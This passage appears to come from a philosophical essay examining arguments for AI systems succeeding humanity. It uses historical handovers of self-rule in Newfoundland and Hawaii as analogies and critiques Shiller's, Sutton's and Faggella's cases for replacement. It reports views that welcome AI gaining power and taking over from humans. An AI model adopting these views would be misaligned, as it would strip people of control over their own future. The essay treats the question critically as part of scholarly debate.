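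The question also doesn't show whether people think sterilising everyone is worse than killing everyone, because respondents judge only which of two steps is bigger. Nor does it test consent, since the catastrophe makes people sterile regardless of their wishes and none of the versions involves people who choose to have no children. An experiment comparing an agreed childless end with one caused by involuntary sterilisation would be more useful here.

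The share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad varied a good deal between groups. In the version with killing, 24 of 65 Oxford students did, compared with 24 of 28 people who had told the researchers that reducing existential risk was their most important cause.

More recent surveys suggest that many people hold some kind of further-loss view, even if they don't rank the losses as Parfit did. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within the next 100 years. About two thirds of their American participants called it bad (68.6 per cent of 185 people in one survey and 66.1 per cent of 251 in another), as did 69.9 per cent of 143 people in China. In each survey, between a fifth and just over a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad.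 Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both were bad. The loss of all human progress was among their most popular reasons for thinking extinction bad.

Coleman and colleagues mention in passing that some people may believe extinction is inevitable and that delaying it therefore makes no real difference in the long run. That is close to the eventual-end objection, but they didn't measure how many people believe it.

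### If only the outcome counts

Some philosophers think consent matters much less than this. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He objected to the loss of happiness, not to celibacy itself, and that loss would be the same whether or not everyone refused willingly.

Consent removes only the complaints of the people who give it. If the trustees of a museum vote unanimously to burn the collection, none of them can complain, but the vote doesn't make the burning all right. Anyone who thinks that future happiness or the survival of humanity matters, apart from its effect on people now alive, should say the same about an agreed end to humanity.

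But a view on which only the total counts has trouble with the four histories. Suppose the population holds steady at 8 billion and everyone lives to exactly eighty unless killed. If births stop in 2120, the people then alive have forty years left on average, or 320 billion years of life in total. If people instead keep having children until somebody kills everyone in 2200, those alive in 2120 still die of old age, and those born later live another 320 billion years between them. The history that ends in mass murder therefore contains twice as much life after 2120, and all its victims are people who would never have existed if humanity had agreed to stop having children.

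A total utilitarian can point to the terror the killing causes. If the killing is instant and unexpected, that reply fails, and the total utilitarian has to call the history with the mass murder the better one, so long as the shortened lives were worth living. Some will accept this and add that almost no real killer should act on such a calculation. Others will count being killed as a bad outcome in itself, apart from the time lost. That is reasonable, but it reintroduces something very like *C*.

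Outcome views that ignore extra lives avoid this result and suit the eventual-end objector better, but they have trouble with sterilisation. If someone put a drug in the world's water that made everyone infertile, and another that stopped them minding, no one would suffer or die early. If only pleasure and pain count, it is hard to find anything wrong with this, yet most people would think that whoever did it had wronged everyone. An objector who relies on such a view to excuse AI succession would have to excuse the drugging too.

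### Choosing an earlier end

In *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, Stoner argues that choosing an early end could be right as well as permissible. He criticizes a common argument for colonies on Mars, that we ought to make the human species last as long as possible. Some defenders of that principle say that rejecting it is incoherent or misanthropic. Stoner's modest claim is that it needn't be either, and his ambitious claim is that we should prefer extinction sooner rather than later.

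Both rest on a story about an explorer called Bea, who crashes on a distant planet and loses all contact with Earth. She becomes fond of its gentle, intelligent, lobster-like inhabitants, who are kind but have no idea of obligation. Then she discovers that her brain waves are killing almost everything on the planet. If she lives, thousands of species will be extinct within ten years. She looks for a technical solution, finds none, and lets herself die. Stoner thinks she should do this, even though for all she knows she is the last human alive.

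He then argues that humanity stands to the Earth as Bea stands to the planet. In a variation that fits an agreed childless end, Bea is harmless, but a child she had would destroy the planet's life. Stoner thinks her obligation to remain childless is at least as strong as the obligation in the original story, because she would give up less to meet it. In another variation, 500 explorers crash together. He admits they would struggle to carry out a joint decision not to reproduce, but calls this a practical difficulty and says they would be to blame if they had children anyway.

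The modest claim seems right, since nothing in Bea's choice is confused or hateful. The ambitious claim depends on whether we are as trapped as she is. Stoner says that people's occasional successes in limiting the damage are never part of a systematic effort. The 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer looks like an exception, and the layer has begun to recover. Stoner replies that if we can change, we must either do so or die out, and may not carry on as we are while hoping to become better people. That demand is fair, but we could meet it by changing, which nearly everyone would prefer.

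His examples also depend on consent in a way he doesn't discuss. Bea decides for herself. If the 500 explorers couldn't agree, that wouldn't entitle a few of them to sterilise the rest by putting something in the food, though someone might try to argue for that on behalf of the planet's inhabitants. Handfield's possible duty to end the species raises the same problem, because a duty to stop having children doesn't automatically permit other people to enforce it.

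Stoner's argument doesn't support the eventual-end objection, though neither Stoner nor the objector is much troubled by extinction. The planet's lobsters will die out whatever Bea does, because its star will age as the Sun will. If an inevitable end were no worse for coming sooner, giving their kind a longer history would be no reason for her to save them. Anyone who admires her for giving them that longer history has to reject premise 2 for lobsters, and would then need a reason to apply it to humans.

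## Newfoundland and Hawaii: self-rule given up and self-rule taken

In 1933, the legislature of Newfoundland, then a self-governing island country off the east coast of Canada, voted to give up self-rule. The Kingdom of Hawaii had lost self-rule forty years earlier, when foreign residents overthrew its queen with help from American troops. Both populations lived on under rulers they hadn't chosen, a kind of period that premise 3 of the eventual-end objection leaves out.

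### Newfoundland

Newfoundland had governed itself since 1855, and by 1933 it was a dominion with the same formal status as Canada and Australia. The First World War added about $35 million to its public debt, and the price of fish fell when the war ended. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934*, the government owed $97 million by 1932 and could not borrow any more.

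The new prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, planned to pay only part of the interest. Britain and Canada feared this would damage the credit of the other dominions, so they lent him money on condition that he accept a royal commission on the country's future. No Newfoundlander sat on it, as Hiller (2010) points out in *The Debates of the Newfoundland Legislature 1933*. Lord Amulree, a Scottish Labour peer, chaired it, and the other two members, including Newfoundland's nominee, were Canadians.

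The commissioners took evidence in private. Meanwhile, officials in London worked out a plan, and Amulree came home to find they expected him to recommend it, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Newfoundland Royal Commission, 1933 (The Amulree Commission)*. Britain would guarantee the debt at a lower interest rate. In return, a governor and six appointed commissioners, three of them from Newfoundland, would run the country until it was "self-supporting" and its people asked for self-government back. In his report, Amulree blamed the crisis on corrupt and wasteful politicians and prescribed "a rest from politics". Most modern scholars think he gave too little weight to the war and the Depression.

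The report came out on 21 November 1933. The legislature met on 27 November, accepted the plan and closed on 2 December. "We know what we give up," Alderdice told the members, but he asked who would hesitate when people were half starving. Britain had insisted that he hold neither an election nor a referendum. Few Newfoundlanders objected, though more might have if they had known how long the arrangement would last.

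The bill that went to the British Parliament provided for revoking Newfoundland's constitution. The Labour MP Sir Stafford Cripps asked the government to "suspend" it instead, for no more than three years (Hansard, 1933). He argued that people would prepare to govern themselves if they could see their constitution coming back, and would otherwise lose the ability. J. H. Thomas, the minister for the dominions, refused to set a date because he thought the old politicians would tell everyone to wait until the British left. But he agreed to the word "suspension", and the Commons accepted it on 20 December, in a debate where MPs complained that they had no printed copy of the change (Hansard, *Clause 1*, 1933).

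The Commission of Government took office on 16 February 1934 and lasted fifteen years. Nobody had defined "self-supporting" or laid down a procedure for restoring self-government. Neary (1983) calls these omissions critical in *Newfoundland's Union with Canada, 1949*. By 1941 Canadian and American military spending had made the country prosperous enough to make Britain interest-free loans. Newfoundlanders still had no vote outside the municipal elections in St John's, the capital, and the British government put off any change until the war in Europe was over.

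In 1946 voters elected a National Convention to recommend options for a referendum. In January 1948, 28 members recorded a preference for responsible government, as Newfoundlanders called their old system, and none for keeping the Commission (proceedings of the National Convention, 1948). The convention also voted 29 to 16 against recommending union with Canada as an option, but Britain put it on the ballot anyway. Britain and Canada had already agreed privately that union was Newfoundland's "natural destiny". The results are in Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums*.

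| Choice | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government as in 1933 | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Commission of Government for five more years | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

Newfoundland became a Canadian province on 31 March 1949. The terms of union in the *British North America Act 1949* restored the executive constitution it had before 16 February 1934 and transferred defence, trade and much else to the federal government.

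Some Newfoundlanders have always suspected a plot. Neary argues that Britain and Canada influenced the choice but didn't make it, since voters had real alternatives and the British had plans ready for restoring self-government if that side won. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Commission of Government, 1934-1949* is harsher, arguing that the Commission's last actions were meant to bring about union. Neary seems right that nobody rigged the vote, but union won by fewer than 7,000 votes, so a small advantage could have decided it.

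### Hawaii

Hawaii had been a single kingdom since 1810, and the United States had recognised its independence since 1826. In 1887 a militia serving a party of mostly American businessmen forced King Kalākaua to sign a constitution that stripped him of his power and many native Hawaiians of their rights. His sister Liliuokalani succeeded him and tried to reverse this. On 16 January 1893 the American minister in Honolulu brought troops ashore. The next day a group of sugar planters, financiers and missionaries' descendants, calling themselves the Committee of Safety, deposed her. She yielded under protest to the United States, not to the committee, until the American government could learn the facts and reinstate her.

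President Grover Cleveland learned the facts of Queen Liliuokalani's overthrow and called for her restoration. Sanford Dole, who led the new government, replied that the United States had no right to interfere in Hawaii's internal affairs. Dole became president of a republic in 1894. After a failed revolt in January 1895, the republic imprisoned Liliuokalani and forced her to abdicate.

When President McKinley sent the Senate a treaty of annexation in 1897, 21,269 native Hawaiians signed a petition against it. That was more than half of the 39,000 native Hawaiians in that year's census, according to the National Archives' *The 1897 Petition Against the Annexation of Hawaii*. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa Library adds about 17,000 signatures on a separate petition to restore the monarchy, for a total of 38,000. Many people must have signed both, since the census count includes children.

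The treaty fell short of the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate. Then the United States went to war with Spain, partly in the Philippines, and Hawaii looked valuable as a naval station. Supporters of annexation switched to a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house, and McKinley signed it on 7 July 1898. The resolution, which Fordham University reproduces, states that the Republic of Hawaii had "signified its consent".

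A century after the overthrow, Congress apologised to native Hawaiians in *Public Law 103-150* (1993). It called the overthrow illegal and acknowledged that they had never given up their claims to sovereignty "either through their monarchy or through a plebiscite or referendum". It also acknowledged that the republic had ceded 1.8 million acres without their consent or any compensation. The law returned nothing to them, and Congress specified that it didn't settle any claims.

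### Five questions about a handover

Each handover had someone's official consent. To judge what that consent is worth, we can ask who decided, what they knew, what alternatives they had, whether anyone could undo the decision, and how it affected people born later.

In Hawaii the people who had seized power formed the government that consented to annexation, so its agreement is no evidence of what Hawaiians wanted. Newfoundland's legislature had a far stronger claim to speak for its people. Voters had elected it seventeen months earlier, after Alderdice promised to look into government by commission, but voting for an inquiry isn't the same as voting for whatever it recommends. Thomas told the Commons, in Hansard's *Newfoundland Bill*, that the petition from Alderdice's government was the best evidence of what Newfoundlanders thought, but he lacked better evidence only because his own government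 had ruled out asking them.

Newfoundland's legislators knew the terms and, as Alderdice said, what they were giving up. But they had eleven days with a report that gave a badly one-sided account of the crisis, and they couldn't know how long the Commission would last because nobody had decided. The American senators who voted to annex Hawaii knew a good deal more. Cleveland's investigator had already concluded that American officials were responsible for the overthrow, and a senator had read the petition aloud in the chamber.

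Newfoundland's alternatives were poor. Amulree's commissioners rejected a default as disastrous, found no buyer for Labrador at the asking price, and reported that neither Newfoundlanders nor Canadians wanted union. Necessity alone doesn't cancel consent, since a patient who agrees to an amputation to save her life has still consented. But Newfoundland was more like a patient whose surgeon represents her creditors and has ruled out a less drastic operation. Historians now criticise the refusal to take default seriously, and Britain had its own reasons for the refusal. The Labour MP Aneurin Bevan said Parliament was "putting the bailiffs in" for the bondholders.

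Liliuokalani could choose only between bloodshed and yielding. Hawaii, a small kingdom with a good harbour, might have fallen to one great power or another before long, but that does not excuse the Committee of Safety, just as a patient's illness does not excuse a nurse who kills them.

Newfoundlanders needed Britain's agreement to regain self-government, but they had no elected body through which to ask for it. Bevan had foreseen this and wanted the bill to include a way for the people themselves to start the process. Thomas answered that the House of Commons could raise the matter at any time, which left the decision with Britain. The suspension did end, though it took a world war. In Hawaii, the United States was the only outside power that could have reversed the overthrow. It tried persuasion, gave up, and then annexed the islands.

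Both decisions affected younger generations. A Newfoundlander who turned twenty-one in 1934 and lived outside St John's could not vote for anything until he was thirty-three. Hawaiian children grew up under an 1896 law that made English the language of instruction in schools. The territory had an appointed governor and a single non-voting delegate in Congress until 1959, when its voters approved statehood. By then planters had brought in so many workers from abroad that native Hawaiians were a minority, and the ballot didn't offer independence.

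### Whether a people can give itself away

Bevan also argued on principle that an elected government may not permanently give away the powers it holds from the people. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau had gone further and argued that the people can't do so either. He thought of sovereignty as the exercise of a people's common will. A people can hand over its power but not its will, because nobody can promise today to want whatever someone else will want tomorrow. So a people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself by that promise, leaving a master and his subjects but no people to be a party to the agreement.

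Newfoundlanders seem to have remained a people between 1934 and 1948, even without self-rule. Hawaiians also acted as a people when they collected 21,269 signatures against annexation, although they had no say in the laws. Rousseau seems to have conflated a people's existence with its authorship of its own history, but a people can exist without that authorship. His argument works well enough for authorship, since people who have promised to obey no longer direct their own history, even if they still share other things.

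Rousseau left more room for emergencies than this suggests. He allowed a ruler's orders to count as the people's will so long as the people were free to oppose them and didn't. He also defended the Roman practice of appointing a dictator in a crisis, provided the term was short and nobody could extend it. Cripps's three-year limit came fairly close to that, but the arrangement Thomas got through Parliament had no time limit.

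John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) concerns individuals. He asked why the law refuses to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this man gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill wrote that freedom can't require "that he should be free not to be free". He added that life constantly requires people to accept particular limits on their freedom, but not to give it up.

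The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. If liberty is a right to do as you please with yourself, it is hard to see why the right should stop there. But Nozick's argument is less help to a legislature, because a majority that hands over a country gives up the liberty of those who voted against the decision and those too young to vote, as well as its own.

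In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill wrote that a free people might accept a temporary dictator in extreme need, but only if the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to their freedom. The Commission of Government did poorly by that standard. Clement Attlee, the future prime minister, visited Newfoundland in 1942 as the minister responsible for it and found that the Commission had made no preparations for restoring self-government.

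Mill did not apply his principles to all peoples. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern those he called barbarians, if it improved them. The socialist MP James Maxton saw the same attitude in Thomas's speeches. Maxton said a balance sheet could show whether Newfoundland was self-supporting, but nobody could say when a nation was morally entitled to govern itself.

### Binding people not yet born

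In 1689 the English Parliament settled the crown on William and Mary and submitted to them on behalf of its members' "heirs and posterities for ever". Edmund Burke relied on this promise in 1790 when he denied that the English had a right to choose their rulers. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament had the power to make such a promise. He argued that each generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it, and called governing from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies".

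In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson used French mortality tables to estimate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen years, and that no generation should run up debts it couldn't pay off in that time. Part of what Newfoundland owed in 1933 went back to a railway finished in 1898, so on Jefferson's principle the living didn't owe that part. The fifteen-year suspension of self-rule fell just inside his limit, but Hawaii's vote on statehood came sixty-six years after the overthrow.

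Madison replied in February 1790 that the living also inherit what the dead have built and can fairly owe something for it. Some debts, such as the one from the American Revolution, benefit later people at least as much as those who took them on. He feared that laws with a known expiry date would cause a struggle each time they ran out, and he thought people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it. Paine agreed with this last point, but Jefferson had already objected that repealing a law is much harder than letting it lapse, because a majority can't always get its way.

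Every generation shapes much of life for later ones, whether it means to or not. Parents choose the language their children grow up speaking, and builders decide where the cities will be. The Newfoundlanders of 1948 were choosing a country for their grandchildren however they voted. If that alone were wrong, no generation could avoid doing wrong. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes argued in 1988 that inherited constitutions can make later people freer by sparing them the need to invent a working way to make decisions.

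Paine can still object to a decision that takes away the power to decide again. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1998 that if a clear majority in a province voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of the country would have to negotiate. The US Supreme Court held in 1869 that a state can leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states. So Newfoundlanders born since 1949 have inherited the decision to join Canada along with a difficult but lawful way to reopen it, while Hawaiians have much less of a lawful way to leave the United States.

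People who can't change their government have a complaint against whoever is refusing them now, however they came to be born. Paine's complaint can rest on that refusal, which avoids the familiar difficulty that people born long after a permanent handover owe their existence to the decision they complain of.

### Where the comparison stops

In both cases other people took over, so authorship of human history as a whole stayed with humans. Newfoundlanders could vote in Canadian elections after 1949, and Hawaiians eventually got full votes in American ones. Both peoples also had powerful outsiders who would listen to them. Bevan and Cripps spoke up for Newfoundlanders in a parliament that Newfoundlanders didn't elect, and four Hawaiian delegates spent nearly three months in Washington winning over senators. If all of humanity gave up authorship at once, as it might in AI succession, there would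 be no human outsiders left to appeal to. The two cases therefore probably make such a handover look easier to reverse than it would be.

These two cases may also make AI successors look greedier than they need be. The Committee of Safety had sugar profits to protect, and the British government was concerned about the empire's credit. A successor with no such interests might govern more fairly than either, but the people under it would still have to ask it to restore their self-government.

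## Handing the future to AI successors on purpose

Some people want AI systems to take over because they expect them to do better than any human ruler has. In September 2025 a group of them met at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes the invitation-only event, whose guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI should be a tool that helps people flourish, the organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

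Samuel says that the view isn't fringe and is becoming highly influential. Samuel may be right about its influence, but Faggella's joke is better evidence of how many people hold it. Carson's presence shows that people can attend a symposium without agreeing with it. In a 2023 survey cited in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, 55 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. But the question was about danger, and someone could worry about that and still welcome a kind and wise successor.

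Some guests hoped to improve human beings and keep a version of them going, while others wanted descendants who were no longer human. A researcher at a large AI company told Samuel it would be fine if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing.

### Mind children

The idea is older than today's AI companies. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world. In a passage that opens The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he wrote that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He compared intelligent machines to children who help their parents for a while, then leave to seek their fortunes as the parents fade away. He didn't mean this as a warning. He thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also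 described how a robot surgeon might copy a person's mind into a computer bit by bit, so that some people could join their successors.

Comparing AI successors to children is appealing because parents do give way to their children. But parents give way because they grow old and die, and the heirs in each generation include the children of most families. Only a few companies would be the parents of AI successors. Someone could answer that millions of people helped raise these systems, which learn from their writing. This is partly right, though influencing someone through writing is not the same as being their parent.

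Faggella thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to the flame of a torch that humanity carries. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it. He has little patience with people who want to keep the species as it is, and once posted that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. But he doesn't welcome just any successor, and he and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed in an interview which kinds of succession to avoid.

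Much depends on whether the successors would be conscious, and nobody knows how to check. Suppose, as before, that human lives are worth 10 and AI lives 12, that there would be equal numbers of each, and that AI systems without consciousness have lives worth nothing. A handover then breaks even only if the chance that they are conscious is

10 ÷ 12 ≈ 83 per cent.

If the AI systems were ten times as numerous, the break-even chance would drop to about 8 per cent. So a person who counts every added life might replace humanity with systems that probably feel nothing. Faggella's own view implies that this would be reckless, because the only flame in the world would probably go out.

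A torch can also light another torch and go on burning. If the aim is to spread consciousness, people could create conscious machines without dying out or giving up authorship. Faggella's image gives no reason for replacement, so anyone who favors it needs a separate argument.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's reason is that resources are limited. His argument, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes roughly like this:

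1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to make them without human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and ageing.
3. When people can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
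4. The effort, land and energy that keep human beings alive would support better lives if people spent them on artificial creatures.
5. So once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller's defense of step 3 starts with the widely accepted claim that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by overheating the planet, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to our decision. Since our decision wouldn't make those people worse off, it must be wrong because we would be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If we must avoid the worse future, Shiller sees no good reason why we wouldn't also have to choose the better one.

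Shiller's proposal for replacing humanity rules out force and suicide, and he accepts that people may have a right to natural children. Each human generation would be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial offspring for company. He says replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but does not claim that we would be wrong to refuse. Eric Dietrich had already argued in Philosophy Now in 2007 that the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be to build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction.

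Shiller rejects the suggestion that people could improve themselves instead, replying that it is probably easier to design a new creature than to repair an old one, and that even perfect humans would need farmland. Shiller answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that if the species is worth preserving, a token number of people in small communities would be enough. With that concession, the argument no longer requires extinction, only that nearly all the resources go to the successors, who would presumably then direct the future.

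Shiller says sceptics can reject the conclusion in three ways. They can deny that people could ever make artificial minds or know that they had, say that something about human beings is irreplaceable, or say that we owe future generations very little. He calls the first reply very reasonable, especially the doubt about whether we could know, but points out that it leaves the moral question open.

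Sceptics can also challenge Shiller's claim that we would lose little. If Scheffler is even partly right, people who know that no human generations will follow them lose some of the point of their work, and the company of intelligent machines might not restore it. Shiller regards our attachment to our own species as a bias like favouring one's own race or sex, but people who lose something they are attached to are still worse off, even if outsiders don't share the attachment. Shiller could reply that the successors would benefit so much that our loss is small by comparison. That reply depends on how much better their lives would be, and on whether we should count the extra lives that the same resources could support.

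Shiller also cites Lenman for the claim that an earlier end to humanity isn't bad in itself. Yet in a footnote he says that the case for replacement grows stronger if the successors' utopia lasts, because the benefits keep accruing. If a long utopia is better than a short one, it is hard to see why a long human history isn't better than a short one, provided human lives are worth living. He could answer that length matters when we choose between a happier population and a less happy one, but not when we choose between a population and none. That answer is coherent, but it gives us no reason to prefer his utopia to an empty planet.

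### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession will happen whether or not anyone argues for it. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four steps in 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
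3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI systems or AI-augmented people will take over. He calls this one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and thinks we should be proud of it. He accepts that it could turn out badly, and he wants any change to be voluntary. He also thinks people overestimate what they would be giving up, since most have no influence over nation states or atom bombs. He appeared on Faggella's podcast in an episode called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

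The first step is true, but countries don't need a common government to agree on a single prohibition. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being in the three decades since Dolly the sheep was born, even though no world government exists to prevent it. AI is a harder case because a powerful AI offers far more money and military advantage than cloning a person does. The second and third steps seem likely enough, if only because so many people are working on them.

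The fourth step is the most doubtful. Humans dominate less intelligent animals, but the most intelligent people don't usually run countries, and Sutton's own complaints about who controls the atom bombs suggest that he knows this. AI systems would probably get much of their power because people gave it to them. Competition might push people to hand it over gradually, but then the outcome would hardly be voluntary.

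Even someone who finds each step 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion only about 66 per cent likely. That makes it worth taking seriously but far from inevitable. The conclusion is also weaker than it first seems, because it would be true if augmented people took over, who might count as human beings still directing their own history.

### Two kinds of inevitability

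"It's going to happen anyway" can mean that humanity must end or that AI must take over. The evidence that humanity must end is largely astronomical and doesn't depend on what anybody decides. The claim that AI must take over is a prediction about what researchers, companies and governments will do, possibly within decades.

Humanity must eventually end, but that doesn't mean AI must take over. People could refuse every proposal for succession until the oceans evaporated and then die out without a successor. An AI takeover also wouldn't mean that humanity must end, since people might live on under AI rule for as long as the planet allowed.

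The eventual-end objection seems to support AI succession more strongly if we confuse humanity's eventual end with the forecast that AI will soon replace us, because the forecast then seems as certain as the astronomy. If an engineer says the end is coming anyway and is thinking of the Sun, she has no reason to expect it to come from her own laboratory. If she is thinking of rival laboratories, she may have a reason to expect AI succession soon, but she is helping to bring it about. If every company builds successors only because the others will, the prediction comes true largely because they believe it. The prediction can still be true, as in an arms race, but it is a poor excuse for joining in, just as a guard who robs a bank can't excuse himself by saying that the other guards were about to do it.

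### Ideas that make people feel better

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, tries to explain why such ideas spread. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could escape human control, but they also want to see themselves as good. Others feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, or want to be on the winning side. Many have learned to expect new technology to make life better. An ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as heroic, desirable or inevitable relieves all of this discomfort, so Kulveit expects it to catch on among the people who build AI.

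The explanation is plausible, though Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. He says he is asking why the ideas spread, regardless of whether they are true. He also says he believes they are false and dangerous, and he gives separate reasons for that. Those reasons are needed because how people come to believe an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and benzene does have a ring structure.

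Still, if successionism would spread among AI researchers whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is little evidence for it. Researchers also have good reason to recheck a theory that makes them the heroes.

One reader of Kulveit's post complained that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety. Shiller, on the other side, attributes resistance to replacement to attachment and bias. Even if both diagnoses are correct, they don't show whether replacement would be good. Similarly, the thought that humanity will end anyway may comfort someone who is building a successor, and it made Alvy Singer miserable, but neither reaction bears on whether the eventual-end objection is right.

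### The doomed species and its heirs

Some people see humanity's eventual end as a reason to favour AI succession. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler accepted that our species will die out but thought its civilisation and values might survive. Intelligent machines could inherit them and last in conditions that would kill any biological body. On this view, AI succession postpones the end of what we care about.

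Barrow and Tipler hoped that the postponement could last forever. They proposed that once intelligent information-processing arises in the universe, it will never die out. They looked to a universe that eventually collapses, because the collapse might supply unlimited energy for thought. The discovery in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up made a collapse look much less likely. In some models, dark energy weakens and the universe does collapse, but nobody has any evidence that a machine could survive it.

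The argument doesn't depend on machines lasting forever, however. At Voyager 1's speed, the journey to the nearest star would take about 3,000 human generations, but a machine could be switched off for the trip. If machines could survive wherever there are stars, they might last for about 100 trillion years, which is 50,000 to 100,000 times as long as people could last on Earth.

Finneron-Burns explains that the case for AI succession should persuade philosophers who think that what matters about humanity is its reason, art, science and flourishing, whoever has them. She suggests that, since human extinction is almost certain eventually, perhaps they should stop trying to delay it and work on whatever is most likely to carry those things on, including conscious machines. She presents this as an implication of their view, which she doesn't share.

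An advocate of succession can't consistently use both this reversed argument, that succession is good because it delays the end, and the eventual-end objection, that the date of the end doesn't matter. If an inevitable end is no worse for coming sooner, it is no better for coming later, and we gain nothing from our heirs lasting 100 trillion years.

The reversed argument doesn't favour a handover soon either. Waiting 1,000 years to find out whether machines are conscious would use up a millionth of the billion years we probably have. An asteroid or a war might kill everybody before then, so there is a case for building machines that could carry on if that happened. But we wouldn't have to hand over power to them in the meantime.

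### Whether it would be the same history

Humanity's end is postponed only if whatever continues is still ours in some sense. *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, a Truthdig article by a critic of succession, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Many enthusiasts for succession fear only final extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) points out that two people can therefore agree that we should avoid "human extinction" and want opposite things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and many AI systems would fit that description.

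Finneron-Burns tests definitions of humanity on four imaginary cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a world tyranny. In the fourth, the last people die and leave conscious machines that think, make art and flourish. The table shows whether humanity survives in each case under three definitions.

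| Case | Members of *Homo sapiens* | Human abilities and flourishing, in any body | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few survivors | Yes | No | No |
| The virus | Yes | No | No |
| Universal misery | Yes | No | No |
| Flourishing machines | No | Yes | No |

She prefers the last definition because she thinks it captures what many people value about humanity, but she admits that anyone who includes human bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she answers that it matters to us whether humans or robots do the science because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the universe.

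That is only a partial reason, because people can extend their sympathies to AI. Sutton says it seems to be up to us whether we regard AI systems as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and are horrified. But Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. So even if we regarded AI successors as family, we would still have to decide whether to trust them.

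Finneron-Burns defines the survival of humanity, which isn't quite the same as the continuation of its history. If AI systems governed a healthy, cultured and happy human population, humanity would survive on her definition, but it would no longer direct its own history. To decide whether AI successors would continue our history, we need to ask how they would be connected to it.

To carry on humanity, AI successors would at least have to know about it. Finneron-Burns discusses a case from Johann Frick in which each generation of people starts from scratch and never learns that an earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would be gone. AI systems that had learned from human writing would know more about those who came before them than the people in Frick's case do.

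But knowing our history isn't enough to continue it. Mehmed II knew a good deal about the Romans and called himself Caesar of Rome after he captured Constantinople in 1453, but few historians treat his empire as a continuation of theirs. Trajan was born in Spain and wasn't related to the emperor Nerva, but Nerva adopted him as his heir, and his reign clearly belongs to Roman history. Two differences are that the Romans accepted Trajan as their own and that he kept Roman law and institutions going, as did some emperors who had seized power by force. So AI successors would have their best claim to be continuing our history if we had chosen them as heirs and they kept up our institutions and projects.

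Handing the future to AI successors might keep civilization going for trillions of years, but the AIs would decide its course. Humans would lose that role much sooner than if they kept it until the Sun ended life on Earth.

### Who could agree to it

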